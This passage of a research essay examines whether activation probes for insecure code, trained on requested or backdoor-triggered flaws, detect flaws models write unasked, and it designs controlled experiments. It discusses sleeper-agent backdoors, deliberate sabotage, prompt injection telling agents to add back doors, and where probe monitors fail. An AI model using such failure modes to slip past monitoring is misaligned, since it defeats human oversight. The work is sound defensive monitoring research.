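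| Unnoticed but familiar | The model represents the code but not the danger | It can explain the flaw | Patterns in the code that go with the flaw |
| Unfamiliar | The model represents the code but not the danger | It misses the flaw | The same patterns, if the training labels cover them |

A probe trained on requested vulnerabilities is most likely to detect unrequested ones that the model notices, because in both cases the model represents the vulnerability as it writes the code. But a model that leaves out a check because it expects a firewall to do the job isn't trying to plant a flaw, and may not represent its code as harmful.

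Noticing is also common when the code turns out well. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, security words were at least as frequent in the reasoning behind secure programs as in the reasoning behind insecure ones. For Kimi-K3 on SecCodeBench, they appeared in 58.8 per cent of the secure runs and 29.6 per cent of the insecure runs. A detector that responded only to those words would have an AUROC of

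$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.296 - 0.588) \approx 0.35$$

so it would tend to rank secure code as more dangerous. A probe that had learned to recognise thoughts about vulnerabilities might do the same. To be useful, it would have to distinguish a danger that the model left in place from one that it went on to fix, and training on requested flaws gives it no examples of the second kind.

The share of noticed flaws therefore makes a large difference to how well instructed data could work. Take the earlier example in which a probe trained on requested flaws scored 0.93 on deliberate sabotage and 0.52 on careless mistakes, and suppose generously that noticed flaws look like sabotage. If 72 per cent of flaws are noticed, the probe's overall score is

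$$0.72 \times 0.93 + 0.28 \times 0.52 \approx 0.82$$

The value is 0.61 if we use 22.6 per cent, the share of Qwen3.6's insecure CWEval runs that mentioned security. Neither percentage is a good estimate for everyday coding, but the lower one comes from ordinary prompts.

If a flaw goes unnoticed, the model may have no representation of danger for a probe to detect, so the probe has to rely on the code. It could learn that queries built by pasting strings together tend to be labeled insecure, much as probes that read human-written code do. This requires training examples that contain the mistakes models make, which a collection of requested flaws may not include. Predicting the flaw at the last prompt token looks harder still, although Sternfeld's command injection result suggests that some omissions are partly determined by then.

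If the model is familiar with a type of flaw, it may help to run the model on the function again with a question about security. The model might then represent a danger that it did not represent during the original task, and a probe could use those activations. In training, the question would have to accompany secure and insecure code equally often, or it would become another confound. A second pass through the same model helps less with an unfamiliar flaw, such as an unguarded memory calculation that the model treats as normal C. A different model might work better in that case.

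## Probes trained on vulnerable code and its repair

Several researchers have trained probes on functions before and after a security repair, with a second model reading the finished code. No instruction or trigger can inflate the scores, so these experiments roughly indicate how strong the security signal is when a model only reads code.

Probes trained on vulnerable code and its repair are less informative about a model writing its own code. A model produces the same activations for a token whoever wrote it, as long as the preceding text is the same. But in ordinary use that text includes a developer's request, and the mistakes are the model's rather than a human programmer's. These probes also can't predict a flaw before the code exists, which Sternfeld and colleagues tried to do, or show whether a model detects the flaws it writes.

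### Trained and untrained types of flaw

Wiryadi trained probes on Python functions from SVEN with four types of flaw: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. No project contributed functions to both the training and test sets. On 152 held-out functions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 across the five models. When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, 49 to 52 per cent of their answers were right.

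A harder test used disclosed vulnerabilities of types missing from the training data. In the 147 cases where the repair changed a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher 61 to 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On disclosed vulnerabilities of the four trained types, the range was 65 to 80 per cent, although that set also includes repairs to several functions. Some of what the probes learned therefore applies to new types of flaw, but probably not all of it. In preliminary runs on types found mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the small sample or the type of flaw was responsible.

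*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* also uses SVEN, and trains a separate probe for each of nine flaw types. The model read either the function alone or the function preceded by worked examples, some vulnerable and some secure, with the correct verdicts. The table gives the average accuracy for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model.

| Model size | Asking the model | Probe, code alone | Probe, after worked examples |
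|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| 7B | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14B | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The examples preceded both secure and vulnerable functions, so they couldn't reveal the label. They may have helped by getting the model to process the function as a possible security problem, which would support the earlier suggestion of a second pass with a question about security. Or they may only have shown the model what vulnerable code looks like in SVEN.

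The gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. Every accuracy for a single flaw type is a multiple of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten test functions per type and 90 in all. The standard error of each gain would then be around six percentage points, and only the 7B model's gain of 11 points is well above that. The 14B model's probes were about 90 per cent accurate on the four flaw types that are mostly in Python and about 70 per cent accurate on the five that are mostly in C, which fits Wiryadi's trouble with C.

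### Ordering a pair and judging a single function

Using 1,618 pairs of C functions, Melo and colleagues found a difference-in-means direction that scored the vulnerable version higher than its repair in 87 to 88 per cent of held-out pairs. But when a logistic regression probe scored functions from the same pairs one at a time, its AUROC never exceeded 0.648, and a small neural network did no better.

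An invented example with four functions shows how both can be true. The numbers are a probe's scores, and a higher score marks a function as more likely to be vulnerable.

| Function | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Image parser | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Network driver | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| String copier | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Date formatter | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The probe scores each vulnerable version above its own repair, but AUROC compares each vulnerable version with all four repaired ones. The vulnerable image parser outscores all four, the driver three, the string copier two and the date formatter one, so 10 of the 16 comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 0.625. No alarm threshold works well either. For example, a threshold of 5 flags both versions of the parser and the driver and misses the other two flaws. The scores mostly reflect what the function does, and the flaw adds only 0.1.

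The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for real data. Let a flaw raise the score by $\Delta$. Let $C$ be the variance that the two versions of a function share, and $N$ the variance particular to each version. With Gaussian noise,

$$\text{share of pairs ordered correctly} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(C+N)}}\right)$$

To give values of 0.875 and 0.648, the expressions in brackets must equal 1.150 and 0.380. Their ratio is about 3.03, so $(C+N)/N \approx 9.2$, and a function and its repair share about 89 per cent of the variance. This is only a consistency check, because Melo and colleagues calculated the two results differently. They ordered the pairs using raw activations, but rescaled the activations and compressed them to 50 dimensions before training the single-function probe.

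Another of their findings suggests that the activations mainly reflect what the code does. When they trained probes to tell one type of flaw from another, using only vulnerable functions, the median AUROC was 0.877. A buffer overflow and an SQL injection flaw usually occur in very different code, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting either flaw.

A monitor for newly written code has to assess each function on its own, because the repaired version doesn't exist yet. In code review, the versions before and after a proposed change can be compared. Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in code review to flag edits that move the activations towards the riskier side.

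Newer models have not made single functions much easier to judge. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) used three recent open models and a larger probe that learns which tokens to weight most. It tested the probe on PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions with paired repairs, and gave the models extra context such as static-analysis warnings and details of the surrounding code. Accuracy was 59 to 60 per cent. The probe labelled both versions correctly in 20 to 22 per cent of pairs and got both wrong in 2 to 3 per cent. In the remaining three quarters it gave both versions the same label, so one was right and the other wrong. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average over the tokens lowered validation accuracy by 4.2 points, as one would expect if only a few tokens contain evidence of a flaw.

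### Repairs change the length

Function length is a confound in repair pairs, because programmers often fix a vulnerability by adding a check, which makes the function longer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) trained probes on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, using activations from 67 open models. The probes ordered 76 to 83 per cent of the pairs correctly. But the repaired version was longer in 87.5 per cent of pairs, so always labelling the shorter function vulnerable would have been more accurate than any of the probes.

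The probes used more than length. On 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5 per cent, the median probe was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a classifier based on word frequencies. But on the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median fell to 55 per cent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on code that a patch adds. Such a probe may catch functions that lack a familiar kind of check, but it would be much less useful when the flaw is code that should have been deleted, or when a check is present but wrong.

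Length can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied smaller code models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27 per cent of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38 per cent of the longest, so the detectors learned to associate length with vulnerability. Repairs usually lengthen functions, so the detectors tended to rate the repaired version as more likely to be vulnerable. When the repair lengthened the function by more than 15 per cent, one detector, CodeBERT, gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 25.8 per cent of pairs. Padding the vulnerable function with comments that contained no words was enough to raise its score.

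Longer functions are more often vulnerable, but a probe trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions could learn the opposite, that short functions are risky. It would score well on new pairs but tend to rank a project's functions the wrong way round. Rules this crude can perform well. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, found that a classifier using only simple measurements of code did as well as leading language models at finding vulnerabilities.

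Melo and colleagues checked whether code length explained their probes' results. In their C data the vulnerable versions are 20 per cent longer on average, the opposite of the usual pattern. The best single-function AUROCs were still 0.64 to 0.66 after they removed the part of the activations that length predicts, so length doesn't explain that result. Their reported figures for this control don't cover the ordering of pairs, where length could matter more.

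Function length may explain the ordering result. The direction hardly changed from layer 3 to layer 23, with an average cosine of 0.993 between layers, and then became almost perpendicular to its earlier orientation at the last layer. This resembles a pattern in many language models, where the first token has a few enormous activation values that appear in early layers and disappear near the end. If one of these values is 10,000 and the other tokens have values near zero, the average over tokens is about 20 for a 500-token function and 18.2 for a 550-token one, so the average falls as length grows. A difference in means on raw activations could easily pick this up. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by leaving the first token out of the average.

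Melo and colleagues warn that the direction may partly reflect code changes in general. Checking this would require pairs from commits that tidied code without fixing a vulnerability, and they found very little such data for C.

### A direction from choosing between two snippets

Wendlinger and colleagues avoided some of these problems by putting both versions in the same prompt. They showed the model a secure and an insecure snippet from CyberNative's synthetic pairs, marked (A) and (B) in random order, and asked which one it would choose. They then supplied the answer themselves, once with the letter of the secure snippet and once with the letter of the insecure one, and recorded the activations each time. The security direction is the average difference:

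$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{secure choice}} - h_i^{\text{insecure choice}}\right)$$

The text before the answer is identical in both cases, so $v$ can't reflect the length or vocabulary of the text as a whole. It can still reflect differences other than security between the chosen snippet and the rejected one. The published example prompt doesn't mention security, and the corrected snippet may look more modern or more careful. If the model would have picked that snippet anyway, $v$ may partly represent the difference between an answer the model would give and one it would not.

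Their claim that models are often aware of flaws as they write them rests mainly on token alignment, as in the MD5 example described earlier. In that example, they compute the cosine between $v$ and each token's layer-15 activation in two password functions, then colour the three tokens with the highest values and the three with the lowest. The three highest were all in the secure function.

This is weak support for the claim. Any pair of programs has three highest and three lowest tokens, so the colouring will always highlight something. To show that it highlights vulnerabilities, they would need to report how often low values coincide with flaws across many programs and how often low values appear in secure code. They also built $v$ from the activations at an answer letter, after the model had read two complete snippets, but applied it to tokens in the middle of a single program, where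 the same direction may not represent the same thing.

Steering provides better evidence that the direction is related to security, at least in some models. Adding $v$ to the activations of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite raised the share of its working programs that were secure from 60.0 to 65.0 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 56.5 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, which supplied most of the evidence about internal representations, adding $v$ raised the share only from 61.5 to 61.9 per cent, well within the margin of error. But more of Llama's programs worked, so the share of all its programs that were both working and secure rose from 49.7 to 52.9 per cent. Steering a model towards safer code doesn't show that the model had recognised the flaw it was about to write.

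### The gap from the near-perfect scores

The table compares some of these results with the scores from triggered and instructed data.

| Data | What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sleeper agent | Coding questions dated 2024 from other prompts | 0.993 |
| Kumar's instructed lies | Answers to prompts asking for a lie from answers to prompts asking for honesty | 0.998 to 1.000 |
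| Python repairs (Wiryadi) | Vulnerable functions from repaired ones, same flaw types as in training | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| C repairs (Melo and colleagues) | Vulnerable functions from repaired ones | At most 0.648 |

Under the earlier formula, an AUROC of 0.998 requires the two classes to be about 4.1 noise units apart, while 0.85 requires about 1.5 and 0.648 about 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a requested flaw would affect the activations much more than a spontaneous one. If a probe for requested vulnerabilities scored 0.998, one would naturally suspect that most of the separation came from the request or from other features of the data.

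The gap doesn't prove this, though, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Neither near-perfect score is for detecting vulnerabilities, and both tasks may be much easier than noticing a missing bounds check. Anthropic also used a model comparable to Claude 2, while most of the repair studies used open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. A more capable model might represent vulnerabilities more clearly, although Lbath and Amini's results with recent models show little sign of this.

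Differences in the labels could account for much of the gap. A prompt-based label is always right about the prompt, but a repair commit may change functions that never had a flaw. Suppose only a share $q$ of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, and the rest are as safe as the repaired ones. Counting ties as half, a perfect vulnerability detector would have an AUROC of

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

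In the audits of repair datasets described earlier, 25 to 60 per cent of the labels were correct. If those figures apply to the functions labelled vulnerable, even a perfect detector would score only 0.63 to 0.80. Cichoń and Dmitruk add that some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could label them correctly by reading the function alone.

Bad labels are unlikely to fully explain Melo and colleagues' low AUROC. Their direction ordered 87 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, and bad labels limit that score in the same way. If the direction detected only real flaws, at least 74 per cent of the pairs must contain one, and a perfect detector could then reach an AUROC of about 0.87 on single functions. If fewer pairs contain a real flaw, the direction must be ordering some pairs by something other than security, such as length.

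Repair pairs are also an unusually hard test because the two versions are nearly identical. Yan and Yao's probes did better, with accuracies of 71 to 87 per cent, but their safe and vulnerable programs usually differed by much more than the flaw. Some of the gap between 0.65 and 0.99 may therefore come from how similar the two classes of code are, and that part would remain even if nobody had asked for a flaw.

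## How to build data that separates instruction from insecurity

The message function alone is not enough for an experiment, because a probe trained and tested on one function could just learn that function's quirks. Suppose a team has 400 similar tasks, each to write a short Python function that puts a user's input into a database query, for instance to save a message, look up an order or change an address. The team wants to know whether a probe trained on SQL injection flaws that a model was asked to write will also detect the flaws a model writes unasked.

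### Collecting the answers

The team writes two prompts for each task. One describes the function and adds a harmless requirement, such as a maximum line length. The other replaces that requirement with a request for an SQL injection flaw, so the presence of an extra requirement doesn't distinguish the two prompts. The team should word the request in many ways, because wording explained most of the variation among the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested.

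The model answers each prompt ten times with random sampling, which gives 8,000 answers, and the team stores the activations as it writes. Yan and Yao also drew ten answers per prompt, then removed duplicate programs. Removing duplicates makes sense for training but distorts the flaw rate, because a flawed function that the model writes eight times out of ten is counted only once. Luikham kept two versions of the spontaneous deception data, a balanced one for probes and an unpruned one for measuring how often the model deceived. A code dataset also needs both a balanced version and an unpruned one.

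### Labelling by running the code

Two tests label every answer. The functional test saves "hello" for user 3 and checks for one new row with the right author and text. The security test sends the hostile message about user 7 and checks that no row appears in user 7's name.

Small details in these tests can change how a function is classified. If the functional test used "I can't come", the version that pastes text into the SQL command would crash on the apostrophe and count as broken instead of insecure. The attack also has to suit the database. A textbook attack ends the first command and adds a second one that deletes a table, but Python's built-in SQLite module can't run two commands in one call, so a vulnerable function would pass the security test. The message about user 7 works because it adds a second row within a single command.

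The test should attack every input as well. A function might double each apostrophe in the message, which makes the message safe in SQLite, but still paste the user's number straight into the SQL. If that number arrives as text from a web request, an attacker can send `3, 'hi'), (7` as the number and `I resign` as the message, and the forged row appears again.

The team discards answers that fail the functional test and sorts the rest into the four cells described earlier. The counts here are invented.

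| | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2,900 | 700 |
| Prompt requesting a flaw | 300 | 3,200 |

Taking 300 answers from each cell makes the request equally common in both classes, so the request cancels out in the difference in means. The smallest cell limits the size of this balanced set. The team should also match the cells by task as far as possible. Otherwise the secure answers may come mostly from easy tasks, and the probe can learn the topic instead of insecurity.

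### Splitting by task

All answers to a task, under every prompt, belong on the same side of the train-test split. Nearly identical tasks, such as saving a message and saving a comment, also belong on the same side as each other.

Lbath and Amini, working with human-written C and C++ code, always kept functions from the same commit on the same side of the split. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points when they did the same with whole projects. But ten answers to one prompt can be much more alike than two functions from one project, so a careless split could inflate accuracy more here. Lbath and Amini's accuracy was also 6 points lower on their final test set, which contains newer code than the training set, so a team that expects to use its probe for years should keep some recent tasks for testing.

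The team also has to choose the layer using only training tasks. It should compute error bars by resampling whole tasks. If 80 test tasks have ten answers each and a model tends to repeat itself, the test set contains much less information than 800 independent answers would.

### Changing the instruction

The most direct control compares the probe's scores on secure functions written despite a request for a flaw with its scores on secure functions from ordinary prompts. An AUROC near 0.5 means the request doesn't affect the probe's scores. An AUROC near 1, like the one Kumar found for failed lies, means the probe detects the request or the intention it produces.

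Making the flaw impossible can help separate instruction from insecurity. For example, some tasks could allow database access only through a helper function that always uses placeholders. A model that tries to plant a flaw will then fail, and its code or written reasoning may show the attempt. If the probe scores these failed attempts no higher than answers in which the model ignored the request, it is probably not detecting intention. Some doubt remains because a model can consider planting a flaw and leave no sign of it.

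The team can also request a different fault, such as a needlessly slow function, and keep only answers that pass the security test. High probe scores on this code would suggest that the probe detects requests for bad work in general. Low scores would rule that out, but the probe might still detect requests for vulnerabilities specifically.

An instruction to avoid SQL injection uses much the same vocabulary as a request for it. If secure code written under this instruction scores high, the probe is probably responding to any mention of security. The most useful answers are the flawed ones the model writes despite the warning, because a probe for insecure code should rank them above secure answers to the same prompt. However, the model may write few of these flawed answers, and a probe that ranks them correctly could still be sensitive to requests for flaws.

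Yan and Yao's results show why the functional test is necessary. Their warnings cut the share of answers with detected deserialization flaws from 64.7 to 11.8 per cent, but also cut the share that worked from 58.8 to 15.7 per cent. So at least 72 per cent of the answers under the warning had no detected flaw but didn't work. Without a functional test, a team would mostly be comparing flawed code with code that doesn't work.

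For triggered insecurity, the team puts the trigger into prompts for a copy of the model that was never trained to respond to it. The team should use its existing probe, because a new one trained to separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts could succeed by detecting the digits. If the trigger raises the probe's scores in this copy too, the trigger's text alone is enough to raise them. If it doesn't, the probe may still be detecting the backdoor rather than insecure code, so the team still has to compare secure and insecure answers from the backdoored model with the trigger present in both.

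### Changing what the model reads

Next, the team removes the request and has the model read the finished code after an ordinary prompt. If requested flaws lose their high scores, those scores depended on the request. If the scores stay high, something in the code is causing them, but it may be one of the telltale differences described earlier. The team can strip comments and docstrings, rename variables, reformat the code and run the model on it again, although this won't change how crude the flaws are or how the program is designed.

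Removing the request can also make the flawed code less likely for the model to produce, perhaps much less likely. When von Klinski and colleagues told models to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, the models put more than 99 per cent of the probability for the two answers on the wrong one. The team should therefore compare secure and insecure programs that the model finds about equally likely under the ordinary prompt. It should also try the opposite swap, placing spontaneous flaws after a request for a flaw, because a probe whose scores all jump after this change is reacting to the prompt.

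The last control is a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains such classifiers on the same data splits as the probe. It counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. It also tests pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. For code, the team should run these classifiers once on the prompt and answer together and once on the answer alone.

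Text classifiers can come close to probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) from word patterns alone, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a text classifier for flattering or overly agreeable answers came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on a Gemma model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic data did much worse than the probe on the evaluation data. The team should therefore compare text classifiers and probes on both spontaneous and requested flaws.

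A high text score on spontaneous flaws isn't necessarily a problem. The pasting version of the message function can be recognised from its text, and if a word counter catches such flaws reliably, the team may not need a probe. A low score doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting the request instead of the flaw, because the activations can carry traces of a request that don't appear in the answer's text.

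### The table to report

For triggered insecurity, the team needs a backdoored copy of the model, trained to write insecure code when a cue is present. The training examples without the cue should be the model's own ordinary answers, including flawed ones, so that its natural flaw rate changes as little as possible. All three kinds of data should then come from this copy, or the probe could succeed by detecting which model produced the activations. The main result is a table of transfer scores.

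Each probe gets the same number of training examples, and the team chooses each probe's layer using only the kind of data that probe was trained on. For instructed and triggered data, the secure examples come from ordinary prompts, as they would if a team collected them in the easiest way. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| Training data | Test: instructed | Test: triggered | Test: spontaneous |
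|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Triggered | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Spontaneous | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The yardstick is the 0.80 in the bottom right corner, which shows how well a probe can detect spontaneous flaws when it trains on them. The instructed probe's 0.53 keeps only a tenth of that probe's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{0.53 - 0.5}{0.80 - 0.5} = 0.1$$

The next table compares this result with two others, also invented. The second row shows how well the instructed probe separates ordinary secure code from secure code written despite a request for insecure code.

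| AUROC | Request dominates | Flaw dominates | Almost no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed probe, requested flaws | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Instructed probe, secure code despite a request | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Instructed probe, spontaneous flaws | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Spontaneous probe, spontaneous flaws | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

When the request dominates, the activations contain useful information about flaws, but the instructed probe hardly uses it. The team should collect spontaneous examples, or at least train on all four cells.

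When the flaw dominates, instructed data keeps 90 per cent of the advantage over guessing and may be good enough. This probe scores lowest of the three on requested flaws, so a team that tested only on those would probably reject it.

In the last column, the instructed probe fails on spontaneous flaws, but so does the probe trained on spontaneous flaws. With 200 secure and 200 insecure test answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if all the answers are independent, so 0.54 could easily be due to chance. This result provides almost no evidence about transfer. The team should check its labels and try other layers, other ways of combining tokens or a more capable model before drawing a conclusion.

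The first three rows also provide a check on the earlier algebra. If the shifts from the request and the flaw simply add up, and the noise is Gaussian, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{requested flaws}}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{secure despite request}}) + \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{spontaneous flaws}})$$

where each $A$ is one of the instructed probe's AUROCs. When the flaw dominates, for example, the right-hand side is $0.25 + 0.74 = 0.99$, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A large mismatch in real data would suggest that the model represents a requested flaw differently from a spontaneous one, although non-Gaussian noise could also cause it.

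### What natural examples cost

Pairs of secure and insecure answers to the same ordinary prompt are the most valuable training data. If every prompt has a flaw rate of 20 per cent, the chance that ten answers include at least one of each is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 0.2^{10} \approx 0.89$$

To get 400 prompts with both outcomes, the team would need about 450 prompts and 4,500 answers.

Now suppose that 70 per cent of prompts always lead to secure code, 10 per cent always lead to a flaw, and the remaining 20 per cent are a coin toss. The average flaw rate is still 20 per cent, but the chance of getting both outcomes is only

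$$0.2 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.5^{10}) \approx 0.20$$

The team now needs about 2,000 prompts and 20,000 answers. The money is better spent on new tasks than on drawing 20 answers per prompt, which would hardly help because most prompts never produce both outcomes.

The uneven case seems closer to reality. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for automation scripts. All three wrote email senders open to template injection and folder watchers open to path traversal, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. Rewording a request may not make the answer secure. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), nearly half of the vulnerabilities from one model, Composer, persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

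A short pilot reduces the number of answers needed. The team can draw four answers per prompt and continue only with prompts that have already produced both outcomes. In the uneven example, about 2,300 prompts would yield 400 useful ones, and the total would fall from 20,000 answers to about 11,500.

The average flaw rate may also be higher than 20 per cent on tasks chosen for their risks. Sternfeld and colleagues' figures imply that 36 to 53 per cent of the working programs for CWEval's original Python prompts were insecure, depending on the model. Tests are likely to take more work than answers, because somebody has to write them for each task. SQL injection tests take relatively little work, since the same hostile inputs and row counts work for many functions.

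Selecting prompts with mixed outcomes leaves out those on which the model always makes the same mistake. These prompts should stay in the test set, where the team can compare the model's answers to them with secure answers to other tasks. For training, the team could get a secure version of each answer by telling the model to avoid the flaw, then have the model read both versions after the ordinary prompt. This brings back some risk that the instruction has left traces in the code.

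### Errors in the labels

Static analysers take less work than tests, but their mistakes can hide a weak signal. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check 1,080 answers from GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 Python tasks. The reviewers found the target flaw in 39 per cent of the answers. The static analyser CodeQL caught 34 per cent of these flaws, and 67 per cent of its alarms were correct. Semgrep, another static analyser, caught 54 per cent, and 52 per cent of its alarms were correct.

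Semgrep passed 60 per cent of the answers, close to the 61 per cent that the reviewers judged secure. The totals were close because its false alarms and missed flaws almost cancelled out, but a probe would still be trained on each wrong label.

The figures for CodeQL imply that about 32 per cent of the answers it passed were vulnerable. If a detector were always right about the code, its AUROC against CodeQL's labels would be only

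$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.67 - 0.32) \approx 0.68$$

A team could easily mistake this for a mediocre probe.

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where a manual check of 40 answers found one false alarm and two missed flaws. That evaluation included 12 queries written for its own scenarios, which may explain much of the difference. The sample was also small. If CodeQL passed 20 of the 40 answers and two of those were flawed, the true share of flawed answers among those it passes could still be about 30 per cent, close to the figure from Firouzi and Ghafari's data.

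Running the code can reveal flaws that analysers miss. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets, including CyberNative's. Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, found nothing wrong with 654 of them. A language model then looked for vulnerabilities in those files, and an agent based on the same model wrote and ran attacks on the vulnerabilities it found. The attacks produced evidence of an exploitable flaw in 95 of the 654 files (14.5 per cent).

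The true share could be higher, because the agent attacked only files that the model had already flagged as possibly flawed, or lower, because the agent judged its own attacks. Much of the code came from collections of deliberately risky examples, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday programs. Still, the result is a good reason not to label code "secure" just because an analyser reports no flaws.

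Test errors also do the most harm in the smallest cell. Suppose the model complies with 95 per cent of requests for a flaw, and the security test misses 5 per cent of flaws. Of 1,000 answers, 950 are insecure and 50 are secure. The test passes about 48 of the insecure answers, so almost half of the code in the "secure despite a request" cell is flawed. With ordinary prompts and a flaw rate of 20 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the code that the same test labels secure would be flawed.

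The control for failed instructions depends entirely on that small cell, so human reviewers should check it first. In this example, they would need to read only about 100 programs.

### When to use instructed data

Requests for insecure code are the right training data when the monitor should catch the request itself. A user might ask for a hidden flaw in a colleague's project, or a web page might contain text telling a coding agent to add a back door. The label should then depend on the request, so the monitor should still raise an alarm if the model writes safe code anyway. The negative examples should include instructions to avoid flaws and, if the team wants to allow them, requests from security teachers.

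Instructed data can also supplement natural examples when these are scarce, but accurate labels are not enough for this purpose. Lbath and colleagues compared AVIATOR with two other tools that inject flaws to create extra training data for vulnerability detectors. VGX succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but made only single-statement edits and covered 23 types of flaw. VulScribeR succeeded about 82 per cent of the time, but produced more natural code and covered more types of flaw.

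Detectors trained with AVIATOR's data had an average F1 score 22 per cent higher than with no extra data, 25 per cent higher than with VGX's data and 3 per cent higher than with VulScribeR's. This implies that VGX's data made the detectors about 2 per cent worse than no extra data, while VulScribeR's made them about 18 per cent better despite its less accurate labels. Variety and realism in the data probably matter for probes too.

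A team that adds code with requested flaws to a probe's training set should have the model read that code after ordinary prompts. It should also ask the same model to rewrite some functions without adding a flaw, so that traces of editing appear in both classes. The validation and test sets should contain only spontaneous flaws. The team can then add requested examples in batches and stop when the validation score no longer improves.
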